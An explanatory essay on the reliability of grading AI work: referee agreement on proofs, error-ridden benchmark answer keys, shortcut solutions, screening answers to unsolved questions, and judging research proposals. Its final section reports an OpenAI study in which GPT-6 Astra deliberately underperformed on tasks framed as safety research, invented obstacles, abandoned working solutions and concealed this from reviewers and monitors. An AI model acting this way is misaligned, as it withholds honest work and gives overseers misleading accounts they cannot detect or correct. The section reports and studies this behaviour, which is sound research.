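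Abouzaid and colleagues give no overall rate of agreement between referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses their results to test AI graders. It excludes the solutions of one error-prone system and, from the remainder, keeps only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. This suggests some disagreement about many of the others, though perhaps only over whether a correct proof needed better citations. When grading the first ten problems, *RMA* (2026) counts a solution as correct or incorrect only if every expert agrees, and otherwise as inconclusive.

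Nobody planted errors in the First Proof solutions or checked the accepted ones in Lean, so the rate at which referees missed errors is unknown. The conditions were also favourable, because each problem already had a human proof of at most eight pages and the referees were specialists working together in one place. Even so, one referee who accepted a solution to a problem about lattices warned that its tangled arguments were hard to check line by line.

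Nature reports that the rules excluded Google's Aletheia, which was built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because neither was public. Stronger systems may make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could be harder for referees to find.

### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks use an answer key instead of a referee, but experts write the key too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exams, contain an error. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of specialist knowledge, seems to have a higher error rate in some subjects. FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, used an AI agent to check its chemistry and biology answers against the scientific literature, and had experts check a sample of the results. The lab's report, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely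 wrong* (2025), estimates that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the answers to text-only questions in these subjects. When the exam's makers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, is oganesson. This is an artificial element, and laboratories have made only a handful of atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid at room temperature, and it may not behave like a noble gas.

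The exam's makers kept questions that leading models got wrong. This could leave many such errors in the exam even if the question writers were careful, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models correctly answer 85% of the others. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter would keep about 143 questions with correct keys and nearly all 50 with wrong keys, so about a quarter of the exam would have wrong keys. The same thing may have happened with the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, most of which Recchia and colleagues chose because GPT-4 had missed them.

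Even a correct answer key can give credit for poor reasoning, because it covers only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reached the right answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. An automatic judge classed between 8% and 44% of correct answers as shortcuts of this kind, depending on the model. On solutions that experts had labelled, the judge matched the experts' labels about 75% of the time and found 61% of the shortcuts.

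Some of these solutions are sound. In one, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, so it searched near the sixth root of that number until it found them. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the question was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes together proves that the answer is right. A reader who only wants the answer can therefore accept the shortcut, even though it is a problem for someone measuring the model's mathematical ability.

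### Questions that nobody has answered

A test made of unanswered questions has no answer key that could contain errors. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million and removed those that were too new, had attracted little interest, or seemed vague or easy. Models then screen each proposed answer, for instance by checking its facts and logic several times and requiring the checks to agree. People review the answers that pass. The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and reviewers have confirmed some of those answers as correct.

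Passing the screen is therefore a good reason for an expert to check an answer, but not enough reason to believe it. Suppose that 25 of a model's 500 answers are right, and that the screen passes 20 of those and 55 of the 475 wrong ones. Then 75 answers (15%) pass, but only 20 of them (27%) are correct. The screen is still useful, because experts can find 20 of the 25 right answers by reading 75 answers instead of 500.

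Nie and colleagues can't measure the screen's accuracy on unsolved questions, so they tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, despite its doubtful answer keys. As models became more capable, their accuracy rose faster at judging answers than at producing them. This supports the idea that checking is easier than answering, but when most answers are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting all of them.

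The final verdict may also come from someone poorly placed to give it. The researchers may treat a question as solved when the person who asked it on Stack Exchange accepts an answer, even though that person asked because they didn't know. Experts can also review answers together on UQ's website, which should help if enough take part.

### Judging research

Experts have even less to check in a research proposal, because its value depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice on about 55 of 92 pairs (60%), compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. Part of the model's lead over guessing may be luck, especially since its score was the highest of several.

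The human figure also shows a lot of disagreement among the experts. The Olympiad judges, who faced a similar two-way choice, agreed with each other on 90% of proofs. The ground truth in *TASTE* is expert opinion, so a model that matched it more often would be a better substitute for the experts, but this would not show that either the model or the experts could tell which research will succeed. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers of safety research may share the same mistaken assumptions, and the same could be true of the experts whose opinions serve as labels.

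Review becomes even harder if the model isn't doing its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra give up on solutions that worked and invent obstacles. These incidents didn't show how often this happened or whether it was specific to safety work, so OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other, and didn't say that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two descriptions.

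A reviewer reading the work could hardly have noticed that the model failed more often on items described as safety research. It left about 90 out of 100 such items incomplete, but it would have left about 84 incomplete without that description. The description caused only about one in fifteen of these failures, and those may look the same as honest failures. If the items are independent, a researcher would need nearly 500 under each description to have a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour too.

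OpenAI found that the weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but did not identify the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A reviewer would also have noticed a refusal.
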